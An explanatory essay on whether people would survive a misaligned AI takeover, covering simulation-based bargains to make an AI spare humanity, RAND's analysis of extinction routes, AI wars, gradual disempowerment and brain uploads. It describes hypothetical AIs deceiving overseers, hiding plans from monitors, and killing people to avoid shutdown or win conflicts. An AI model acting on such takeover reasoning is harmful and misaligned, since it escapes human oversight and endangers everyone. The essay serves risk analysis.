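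Even a minor drive gets some resources if the AI divides them among its drives as a family divides its income, but it may get nothing if the AI ranks whole plans by their total value. For example, a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and who never tires of peaches, will buy only peaches when the prices are equal, rather than one apple for every hundred peaches.

A reader's comment on Greenblatt's notes illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. Killing all 8.3 billion people would lose it 8.3 billion points, as much as it would gain from 8.3 million stars, so it would give up the Sun to keep everyone alive. But the affectable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars, and a year's delay would lose the AI about 200 billion of them, or 200 trillion points. At that rate, it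 would delay its expansion for people's sake by only about 20 minutes.

A "slight" preference for sparing humans can mean two things. A preference that is always worth a billionth of whatever the AI owns would grow with its wealth and easily outweigh a year's delay. A preference with a fixed value, formed while the AI was working in data centres on Earth, could be worth several million stars and still be far too weak to outweigh that delay. Greenblatt means the first kind. He thinks it is natural enough, since even people who care a great deal about doing the most good would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy. His critics think it is a human quirk that a superintelligence would have no reason to share.

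An AI with the right kind of slight preference for keeping people alive might still never act on it. Large organisations are bad at pursuing goals that matter very little to them, because somebody has to remember the goal and make the effort. Greenblatt considers it possible but unlikely that an AI would fail to save people for this reason. He notes that a small motivation might also fail if several AIs were racing to expand and couldn't coordinate, because sparing people could then take up a substantial part of any one AI's resources. Overall, he estimates a probability of around 70 percent that small motivations would be both present and sufficient.

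### Promises and alien customers

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if someone offered it something in return. Humans could try to bargain before they lost control, for instance by giving the AI more freedom in exchange for a promise of safety. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that this would fail because AIs are unlikely to have a human sense of honour and nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. The page describes the AI declining to spend "a substantial fraction of the universe" on us, and people would need much less than that to survive. But a smaller promise has the same problem, because an AI that gains nothing by keeping its word would still do better to break it, even if keeping it took only a billionth of the universe.

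The payment would therefore have to come from someone who still had something to offer after the takeover. As the AI spreads through space, it may eventually meet alien civilisations, some of which might value humans and be willing to pay for them. If the AI thinks there is a 1 percent chance of meeting such a civilisation, and keeping people alive would delay it by a month, the civilisation would have to pay more than about 1.7 billionths of the affectable universe, or about 1.7 trillion stars, for the trade to benefit the AI on average.

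Soares considers it plausible that an AI would sell humans to aliens, though he mostly means selling stored brain scans. Scans would be easier for the AI to keep than living people because they don't require it to preserve an atmosphere or delay construction. Unless the aliens insist on an unbroken line of living humans, the prospect of a sale gives the AI little reason to keep people alive once it has stored their scans.

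The aliens would also need unusual tastes. The reader who devised the points example thinks they would have to be sad that humans in particular were gone, even if a trillion other happy beings existed instead. Another commenter asked Soares why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want a human zoo. One possible answer was that there may be a great many kinds of aliens, so some would want one even if the average alien didn't.

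### The simulation proposal

The most developed of these ideas needs no aliens. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list that an AI might behave well for fear of being in a simulation, and Bostrom discussed a version of the idea briefly in *Superintelligence*. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, set out what he took to be its strongest form:

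1. Suppose people succeed in building an aligned superintelligence, and their descendants come to control a large part of the universe.
2. They use a small share of it to run many simulations of civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations only have to fool an AI that is just capable of taking over its world and hasn't yet built anything much smarter. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, the descendants can use real planets under an artificial sky.
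3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, they watch what it does. They want it to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people alone. It must also alter its own code so that it will let them live freely for at least a billion years, and it must do so before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
4. An AI that complies receives ten planets in the outside world. One that harms people, or that starts testing whether it is in a simulation, gets at most a server to run on.
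5. Now suppose that a misaligned AI takes over our own world. It can't tell whether its world is real, and it may reason that simulated AIs in its position outnumber real ones. It therefore spares people in case somebody is watching.

Once the AI has spread across thousands of galaxies, it may conclude that nobody would bother to simulate so much and that its world is real, but by then it will already have changed its own code.

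How confident would the AI have to be? Let s be the probability it gives to being in one of these simulations, R the reward for complying, and c the cost of sparing people if its world is real. It does better by complying if

s × R > (1 − s) × c.

If the AI gives up one planet by sparing people and the reward is ten planets, s must exceed 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the AI instead loses a year's worth of galaxies, ten planets is far too little and the descendants must offer more.

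Soares argued against earlier versions of this idea in a 2022 essay. He expected an AI to recognise the real world, partly because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could run. An AI could check for this power by solving problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as factoring very large numbers. Matolcsi agrees that people today couldn't fool a superintelligence, but he thinks a civilisation spanning galaxies could fool a young one, especially since the civilisation could tamper with the AI's senses and even its reasoning.

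Soares also asked why anyone running a simulation would reward an AI for being nice to humans rather than for making corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that the AI would look for whoever had a reason to simulate this moment in history, and that the descendants of people who survived it are an obvious candidate. He published the proposal partly so that a future AI could read it and see that some humans intended to carry it out. But if the AI can think of too many other kinds of simulators with conflicting wishes, it may do what it already wanted to do.

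### Bargains without contact

For most purposes, the simulation proposal is a form of acausal trade, a bargain between agents who cannot communicate with or affect each other. Each predicts what the other will do and acts on that prediction, because neither can see whether the other keeps its side of the deal. Here, people in a world where alignment succeeded would use some resources to further an AI's goals, on condition that a similar AI in a world where alignment failed would spare the people there.

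Soares's 2022 essay is about decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Under some decision theories, an agent should cooperate with another agent in cases like this, and his readers had begun to hope that an AI following one of them would leave humanity a few stars. Soares replies that, under these theories, an agent should cooperate only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. An AI that wants paperclips wouldn't cooperate out of fellow feeling. If it faced a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, it would take whatever it could, because the rock will do the same thing however the AI behaves.

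Whoever offers the bargain has to be able to tell an AI that would keep it from one that would cheat. People today can't understand an AI's thinking well enough to do this, and Soares thinks that if they could, they could probably use the same skill to build a good AI in the first place. This is a strong objection to bargaining with an AI before releasing it. It is weaker against Matolcsi's proposal, because his judges are people in the far future who have superintelligent help and can watch how the AI treats a whole simulated world before they reward it.

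Soares also considered a plan in which the AI hands over half the universe and people use part of that half to reward it. In his example, an AI that refuses keeps everything and scores 1. An AI that agrees keeps half and gets another hundredth as a reward, scoring 0.51, so the AI refuses. Because Matolcsi accepts this argument, he asks the AI for only one planet and proposes that the reward come from worlds the AI never controlled.

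Matolcsi also wants to avoid threats, so an AI that ignores the offer still gets its server. Giving in to threats would encourage others to make more of them, so a sensible AI might refuse on principle, and he thinks it would be wrong to torment a simulated AI anyway.

### Whether the winners could afford it

Soares replied in the comments on Matolcsi's post that the simulations contributed nothing. He argued that an AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible would be indifferent between a million simulations that each give it ten planets and a single one that gives it ten million. Matolcsi largely agrees about such an AI, but he would still run the simulations because the first AI to take over might reason more naively and be swayed simply by the odds that it is in a simulation.

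What matters to Soares is whether the worlds in which people stay in control have enough to pay for those in which they don't. Both men have in mind the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which different outcomes of a chance event all happen, in separate branches of reality with different weights. Suppose that people win in a share p of the branches that matter, and that sparing humanity costs an AI one part in five billion, the price of a year's delay. To compensate the AIs in all the other branches, the winners have to give up a fraction

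f = (1 / 5 billion) × (1 − p) / p

of everything they own.

| Share of branches in which people win (p) | Part of the winners' resources needed (f) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 part in about 550 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 5 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.02% |
| 1 in a billion | 20% |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | trillions of times what they own |

Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute to raise about one part in ten million. That would compensate an AI for a year's delay if people win in at least one branch in 500. The AI would lose more by waiting if expansionist aliens are also spreading through space, because they would take some of the territory it could have reached. Matolcsi guesses that the nearest are at least 100 million light years away and puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. The volume calculation used earlier gives about three parts in 100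 million if the AI and the aliens would otherwise meet halfway. That would be about 150 times the loss to cosmic expansion and well above the billionth at the top of Christiano's range.

The last row of the table comes from Soares, who uses 75 coin tosses, or odds of one in 2⁷⁵, as the point at which the winners could not secure even a single star for the losers, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. He argues that a 50 percent chance of success, in the ordinary sense, doesn't mean that people succeed in half of the branches. Similarly, a student may be 50 percent sure of a theorem that is either true in all worlds or true in none. Alignment may be either well within humanity's abilities or far beyond them. If it is far beyond them, nearly every branch that starts from today fails, leaving almost no winners who could help the losers.

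Matolcsi doubts that the outcome is so fixed. Small accidents can determine who falls ill or whether a war stops chip production, and over several decades they change who is born. He argues that if all these accidents together could shift the odds by only one part in 2⁷⁵, one researcher's career could hardly matter either, and Soares would do more good by buying mosquito nets. Soares agreed that 50 years of accidents would make a large difference. His best guess was that saving a doomed world from its present state would take more than 75 lucky coin tosses, but he said he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument.

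Including branches that split from ours earlier in history gives the proposal more resources, because more of those branches end well. It also makes the proposal less reliable, because the people in them are less like us and have more doomed branches to choose from. Soares also expects competition. An AI in another branch might offer to make paperclips in return for staples, and it could outbid the surviving humans if its branch has more weight than theirs.

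It is also uncertain whether the winners would give up planets to rescue people they could never meet from a danger they themselves had escaped long before. One commenter compared Matolcsi's pledge to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thinks a grown man who had become rich might well honour a solemn promise to spend one part in a hundred million of his money that way. A young AI couldn't know whether the winners would keep the pledge either. If it thought they were as likely to keep it as not, s in the earlier formula would be halved, but might still be above 9 percent.

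The proposal can also fail simply because the AI may not take the idea seriously. Many shrewd people would never give up a real planet because of an argument about simulations. So the proposal gives some reason to expect mercy from an AI that reasons in a particular way and believes that people had a fair chance of winning, but nobody knows whether the AI that takes over would be like that.

### What Soares and Christiano concede

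Soares and Christiano disagree less than their tone suggests about whether anyone would survive an AI takeover. Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions, mostly because of conflict among AIs or during the takeover itself. He thinks people should try hard to prevent a takeover whether or not it would kill billions.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. He says he does not confidently rule out a small future for humanity on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer or an alien zoo or maybe even star". He hasn't thought much about which of these is most likely, because he cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe. He gives a low probability to one of the more comfortable outcomes, in which people stay in the solar system with their technology permanently restricted.

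Another participant in the discussion objected that most people care much more about whether their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that everyone will almost certainly die could therefore mislead them about what they care about most, if the speaker thinks people might survive in a preserve. Soares disagreed because most of the exceptions he has in mind involve destroying people's bodies and later reviving a stored copy, which he thinks most people would call death. He said in the later exchange that he was considering adding footnotes to mention the possibility.

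## Whether every last person would die

Most ways of killing people on a vast scale would leave some survivors, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that counted any population below 5,000 as extinction. A disaster would have to kill 99.99994 percent of humanity to meet that definition.

Predicting extinction therefore requires more explanation than predicting a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that people live all over the planet in very different circumstances. They argue that a case for extinction has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and that even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't imply this.

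Suppose a disaster leaves 1,000 isolated communities, each with an independent 1 percent chance of surviving. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But if the air becomes unbreathable, the communities' chances are no longer independent, and they all die together. So extinction is much more plausible if one cause reaches everybody, such as a change to the whole planet or an enemy that keeps looking for survivors.

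### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of extinction risk from AI in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they tried to disprove their own hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

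They examined three routes, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their verdict on each.

| Route | What an AI would need | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Authority over the weapons, or a way to deceive or bypass the people who have it | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | The ability to create and spread them, and then to reach communities that had isolated themselves | Can't say whether extinction is likely, but can't rule it out |
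| Deliberate heating of the planet | Control of chemical production on a huge scale, hidden from monitors | A true extinction threat, though it's unclear what part AI would play |

The world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads couldn't reach everyone, and the researchers expect that some people would survive the fallout and nuclear winter. Ordinary global warming would also leave survivors, who could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the researchers concluded that releasing enough of them would leave people nowhere to live.

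They also concluded that an AI would need four things to kill everyone: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers died. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The study is less reassuring than Vermeer's summary of it, which is that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible, and that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. Its hypothesis was that no conclusive extinction threat could be described, and it calls the heating scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It also acknowledges that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

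The finding about accidents depends on which routes the researchers chose. In all three, the AI attacks a world that people still run, so it needs a deliberate plan and has to conceal it. An AI that already controlled the world could heat the planet as a by-product of industrial expansion, without intending to kill anyone or hiding anything. RAND's analysis supports the claim that enough heating would kill everybody, but it doesn't cover an AI that causes the heating as a by-product.

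In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that conquerors seldom win by killing all their opponents. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands then surrendered. The nonprofit argues that an AI would likewise seize control first and could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

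One reader objected that this reply still didn't name a method, and that nuclear weapons would be no better at killing everyone if humans lost control of the world. The answer was that a ruler can order some of its subjects to kill others, or have them build weapons under a false pretext, and that an AI in control would be in no hurry.

The Observatory is right about what such an AI could do. A takeover would give the AI control of physical systems and remove much of its need to hide, and in time it could replace its human maintainers with robots. But even with billions of years in which to kill everyone, it would do so only if it wanted to or if one of its projects killed them as a side effect.

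### Whether survivors could last

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had to write down their reasoning, which Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later summarised. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes, who don't depend on the rest of civilisation, number about 10,000. The tribes alone would be twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another team doubted that even an AI trying to turn everything into paperclips would search every small island and jungle village for people to use as raw material. A third compared remote villagers to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat to it.

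The institute followed this up in 2023 with an eight-week debate between 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that one of the main disagreements between the two groups was whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. One sceptic pointed out that about three quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live at subsistence level in the countryside, so more than 7 million people would remain even if only they survived. Another suggested Iqaluit, a town in the Canadian Arctic that can be reached only by air or sea. Iqaluit is the weaker example because it depends on fuel and food from the south.

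The worried participants replied that remoteness might not last. One expected an AI to spend years gaining wealth and public favour before it did anything lethal. By then, few people might live out of reach, and the AI would know where they were. Another thought a very advanced civilisation that didn't care about the consequences might need only the equivalent of a small laboratory to cause extinction. A third took little comfort in people's failure to think of a method, since a superintelligence could think of methods that people can't.

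A participant whom the study calls Wesley asked a sceptic to imagine that an alien species arrived on Earth that was far cleverer than people, indifferent to them, and breathed carbon dioxide but was poisoned by oxygen. Wesley then asked whether the sceptic would still say that humans are hard to kill and will be around for ages. The question is a good one because the aliens could kill everyone by changing the air, without having to find anybody.

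The sceptics' argument is strongest for a single disaster that ends, such as a war or a pandemic. If an AI stayed in control, survivors would need to remain safe from it indefinitely. The AI could pursue them, but the raccoon comparison suggests that it might not bother, because a village without electricity won't build a rival superintelligence for centuries and the AI could check on it now and then.

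An AI that changed the planet's climate or air would kill the same villagers without having to hunt them down. One tournament team suggested that an AI might cool the Earth because computers run better in the cold, and another that it might remove oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. These are guesses, and waste heat from a growing industry would warm the planet instead. But a tribe that could survive the collapse of every city couldn't survive either the cooling or the loss of oxygen. People in sealed shelters might last longer, but only until they ran out of something they couldn't replace.

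Another argument is that the AI might stop working before the last humans died. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 paper that maps the reasoning on both sides of the debate, includes one optimist's view that superintelligence will arrive before AI can maintain itself without human infrastructure. On this view, if civilisation collapsed, the AI would lose its power and spare parts, while some people would survive. This is a good reason to expect survivors if an AI causes a collapse by mistake or attacks too soon. The argument is weaker for an AI that understands its dependence, because it could wait until robots could run the power stations.

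### Killing in order to win

Christiano thinks an AI is more likely to kill people in the course of a conflict than for their resources. A secure AI would gain almost nothing by killing people, but during a conflict, killing them might decide who wins. An AI with a modest concern for people might still do it then, as governments that value civilian lives have bombed cities.

The AI may be fighting humans. If it isn't strong enough simply to take control, it might threaten to kill people unless they back down, and carry out some of its threats to make the rest believable. It might also be unable to tell who is planning to shut it down, and find it easier to kill whole populations than to watch them. Christiano expects this of weak AIs in particular. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well below one in a billion using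 much less than a trillionth of its resources.

So a less capable AI might kill more people than a more capable one. A more capable AI could subdue people without killing them, while a less capable one might judge that it has to attack first. An AI far weaker than both of those Christiano compares couldn't kill many people, so the death toll might be highest for AIs of middling ability, which are strong enough to fight humanity but still vulnerable to it.

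But these weaker AIs would find it hardest to kill everyone, because they would depend most on human workers and be least able to track down survivors or transform the planet. A superintelligence would be the most able to kill everyone but would have the least need to kill people. The risk of billions of deaths and the risk of extinction may therefore come mostly from different AIs.

A failed takeover could still be a disaster. An AI might spread a disease or cripple the food supply before people shut it down. The survivors would then control what was left, so a failed takeover is unlikely to cause extinction unless the damage continued after the AI was gone.

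Alternatively, several AIs might fight one another, which Christiano considers the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A month's delay to keep Earth habitable would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals. But suppose two AIs are at war and the industry of each doubles every month. If one pauses for a month to spare the climate, it will have half as much industry as its enemy from then on. Both might prefer a slower race in which people live, but each would need a way to check that the other had slowed down too.

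Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, few people would die in wars between AIs, and whether humans survived would depend on what the winner wanted. Although a sudden takeover by one AI is usually seen as more frightening than a struggle among several, it might kill fewer people at first.

War is a more plausible cause of billions of deaths than of human extinction. The combatants would fight over chip factories, power plants and mines, which a Pacific fishing village doesn't have. After the war, the winner would have no rivals and would again need few resources to spare the survivors. The war would kill everyone only if it ruined the whole planet or lasted long enough for industry to do so. Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion in his notes for Redwood Research, subtitled "Large fractions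 of people will die, but literal human extinction seems unlikely". He adds that moderate disagreements about this probably shouldn't change what people do.

### Catastrophes that need no escape

The argument from containment failure to extinction assumes that an AI kills people because they are in the way of its goal. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI researcher Andrew Critch and mathematician Jacob Tsimerman cover a wider range of events. They define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans.

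They first ask whether anyone intended to kill. If so, they ask whether the intention belonged to a state, another institution, individuals or an AI. This gives five classes, and every possible omnicide falls into at least one. They assign any omnicide that fits several classes to the first one listed. An attack meant for only some people counts as intentional even if it kills nearly everyone, just as courts may treat a bystander's death as murder when the killer was aiming at someone else. They tell a story for each class.

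| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Does an AI escape and take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines outcompete people for land, and people starve | No escape; AIs gain power legally |
| States | Automated border defences retaliate against each other until the whole world is at war | No |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases a lethal disease | No |
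| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity dead rehearses with AI in simulated worlds, then attacks | No |
| An AI | An AI obtains a stolen copy of a more general one, and the two seize power and later kill the survivors | Yes |

In the border-defence story, each government hard-codes the point at which its drones will strike, partly to look tough in negotiations, and leaders who later want to relax those settings fear looking weak. The problem is the limits the developers set, since the drones never act outside them and so are under control in the sense that matters for containment.

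Containment would do little to prevent these human-led disasters, so AI could contribute to the death of nearly everyone without escaping. Restricted deployment might help against the small group, which needs access to a capable AI, but it wouldn't help against a government or company using its own.

However, most of these stories stop a little short of extinction. The war between states kills "almost all humans", and the company's disease kills most of them. The AI story is the only one in which the killers clearly go on to deal with the survivors, after building an economy that no longer needs people. The individuals' attack kills "most or all". It is the strongest candidate for extinction among the human-led stories because the attackers want everyone dead. RAND thought that goal was necessary, but the attackers would still have to reach people who had isolated themselves.

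### Slow losses of power

Critch and Tsimerman's starvation scenario has no malicious actor. In it, robots gain legal rights, do nearly all the work and become most of the voters. Farmland then earns more under solar panels than under crops, so less and less food is grown, and pollution that doesn't harm machines gets worse. People who protest have no economic or political power, and the machines kill some who turn to violence.

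Machines that tried to get as much land as possible could plausibly outbid many people for the fields that feed them. One person's share of cropland could supply 20 kilowatts of solar power, which at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour would sell for about $3,500 a year before the cost of the panels. Billions of people have incomes lower than that. The machines would presumably put panels in the deserts first. Governments could also reserve land for farming, but only for as long as people had some influence over governments.

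*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar process, in which people slowly lose influence as AIs replace them. The argument leads most directly to disempowerment, not extinction. People who no longer mattered to the economy might still receive pensions or own land and shares, and AIs that followed the law would have to leave them their property. For everyone to die, the AIs would also have to take the remaining owners' land or make the planet uninhabitable.

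Whether everyone would die after gradual disempowerment therefore depends, as it does after a violent takeover, on whether the AIs in charge have a use for what humans need and any reason to leave it for humans. Gradual disempowerment gives people longer to notice that something is wrong, but scattered villages would be no safer from a century of environmental change than from a decade of it.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky fears. An accumulative risk builds from smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and the loss of trust in institutions, which weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have withstood. This can happen without any single AI being very powerful or having any particular goal.

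This kind of collapse might be permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe, but it is unlikely to kill everyone. It would probably also stop the chip factories and power stations that AI depends on, leaving no AI to pursue survivors. RAND is right that a remnant population would be more vulnerable to natural disasters. Still, humans have survived natural disasters for roughly 300,000 years, for most of that time in far smaller numbers than today.

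Extinction could also happen without any killing, if people stopped having children. Critch and Tsimerman leave this out because they think sudden deaths are more urgent. With about one child per woman, each generation is half the size of the one before. At that rate, 8.3 billion people would fall to fewer than 5,000 in about 21 generations, or roughly 600 years. This calculation assumes every community behaves the same way. If one small group kept having large families and the AIs left it alone, its descendants would make up most of humanity long before then.

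## Uploading human minds as a way to survive

An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a human mind that runs on a computer, made by copying the structure and activity of a brain. Unlike the possible survivors discussed so far, it would not need air, food or a bearable climate. Nobody has made one, or mapped the complete wiring of any adult animal larger than a fruit fly. People have proposed uploads as a way to put minds with human values in power before AI takes it, to hide from a hostile AI, and to let a victorious AI preserve people using few resources.

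### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the stages of uploading in a 2008 roadmap. First, machines scan a brain finely enough to show its connections. Software then interprets the images to build a model. Finally, a computer runs the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

Present scanning methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect but not how they behave, so researchers also have to record activity in living brains.

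Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would remember the event or say that it didn't.

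| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About 50% | Basic movement |
| Larval zebrafish | Under a million | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% | Some eye and swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | Over 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands | Feeding and grooming circuits |
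| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Whole cortex, with largely inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | Tiny clinical samples | Feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

A complete wiring map doesn't guarantee a working model. Researchers published the worm's map in 1986, and MindStudio describes a robot that later used it to get around obstacles. But many quite different programs can steer a robot, so this doesn't show that the robot's program works as the worm's brain does. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes a harder test, in which the model must respond to a poke or a light as the real worm would, without drifting further from the worm's behaviour over time. By that standard, the simulation of the worm is still unfinished.

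Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the cost for a human brain to about $86 billion.

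A different kind of microscopy might cut that further. It swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections, and also shows some of the molecules that affect how neurons behave. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that scanning one human brain with an optimised version would require 16,000 microscopes running for a year and cost roughly $4 billion. Nobody has yet combined the required speed and resolution.

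Learning is harder to copy than wiring. Most current models keep their connections fixed, so they can't form new memories. According to the essay, a human emulation of this kind would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most. A better emulation requires knowing how each type of neuron changes over hours and days. Researchers can't watch individual connections change across a living brain, because their sharpest microscopes work only on dead tissue. An upload with slightly wrong rules for learning might be "effectively drunk or insane", since even modest chemical changes from drugs or lost sleep alter memory and mood.

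One upload would also require 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the essay, mainly because the computer has to hold three to five petabytes of data about the brain's connections. Renting the chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

### Uploads before superintelligence

The first proposal is to create uploads before anyone builds a superintelligence, so that the first very powerful minds start out with human values. Salamon made this case in a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman. People would understand uploads relatively well, so they could design safeguards in advance. Uploads could also give a cautious project more time to think. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. With a similar lead, uploads that ran a thousand times faster than people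 would experience 4,000 years in which to work on safety.

According to the LessWrong essay, that speed looks out of reach on present hardware. A detailed emulation has to update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, and all its chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At a hundred times human speed, each step would have to take a microsecond, about as long as it takes to send one message between chips. The essay's estimate is at most about five times human speed, which would reduce the 4,000 years to 20.

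Twenty years would still be valuable, but few uploads could use them. By the essay's forecast, 1 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run about 50 uploads. At five times human speed, they would do 250 person-years of thinking a year. This would cost around $8,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior human expert. Simplified emulations might be far cheaper, but the more of the brain a model leaves out, the less reason there is to trust that it kept the person's values.

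Those values might not last anyway. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. The employer could also test thousands of changes to an emulation's training or software and build the next generation from the best performers. Emulations that objected to deletion would be less productive, so competition would favour groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. Shulman calls these groups superorganisms.

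Such selection can work quickly. If one emulation in a thousand belongs to a lineage that grows 10 percent faster each month than the rest, that lineage will be the majority after about six years. Shulman warns that competition could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would consider worthless. A superorganism might also start a war that killed 90 percent of its members, because it could replace them from saved copies.

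But copying can also keep values fixed. If every copy is reset to a tested original after a few weeks, its loyalties have little time to drift. Shulman thinks teams of such copies could enforce a treaty against dangerous technology, or a liberal constitution, but they could equally staff a permanent dictatorship. Salamon makes the same point about whoever holds the saved files. So starting with a decent person's brain isn't enough, and a lot depends on who controls the copies. Shulman suggests carefully choosing and testing the first emulations for benevolence.

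Even well-meaning uploads might go on to build a misaligned AI. Salamon points out that if human researchers can design a general AI, simulated ones can do it faster. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this the risk of a second transition. The world would first have to survive the arrival of uploads and then the arrival of AI. Let a be the risk from uploads themselves, b the later risk from the AI that they build, and c the risk of going straight to AI. Uploads make the world safer only if

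a + (1 − a)b < c.

With a at 5 percent and b at 10 percent, the total is 14.5 percent, a large improvement if c is 30 percent.

But Bostrom also warns that a push for uploads may instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's mind. Partial knowledge of the brain could be enough to build it. If neuromorphic AI carries a 40 percent risk, the push in this example is worthwhile only if the chance of producing it is below about 61 percent. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a research programme is much more likely to solve between 5 and 95 percent of the problem than nearly all of it, and that such partial success would mostly help AI developers. A commenter on the LessWrong version largely agreed but thought that mapping the wiring of whole brains could do more good than harm.

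This objection is somewhat weaker now, because AI has advanced rapidly with little help from brain scans. The LessWrong essay estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would make general AI arrive only about a day sooner. AI's rapid progress also makes uploads much less likely to come first.

### Uploads as a refuge

The second proposal is to use uploads as a backup. Mind Matters' *Are We Doomed Unless We Get Ourselves Digitized?* (2020) relays a suggestion by the writer George Dvorsky that people escape a coming apocalypse by moving into supercomputers elsewhere in the universe. The New Atlantis describes a talk by a speaker who wanted to copy the information in people's minds and store it in several places.

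Backup copies of uploaded minds are a sensible precaution against an asteroid, but they offer little protection from an AI that controls the world's computers, because it could delete, edit or run the copies. Some of those possibilities are worse than death. An AI could torment an uploaded person indefinitely by restarting them from a saved file, whereas death would end the torment of a biological person.

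A running upload would also be hard to hide. At about 700 watts per chip, 20,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, as much as a small town. A stored scan is easier to hide, since four petabytes would fit on fewer than 200 large hard drives. But someone would have to find the drives and build a machine to run the scan. It might therefore help if people survive a war or a failed AI attack, but not if the AI wins and nobody is left.

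Leaving the solar system might not help either. A ship travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light with a 20-year head start would be 0.2 light years away. A pursuer ten times as fast would catch it in a little over two years. The passengers' safety would therefore depend on the AI deciding that they weren't worth chasing.

### Uploads that the AI keeps

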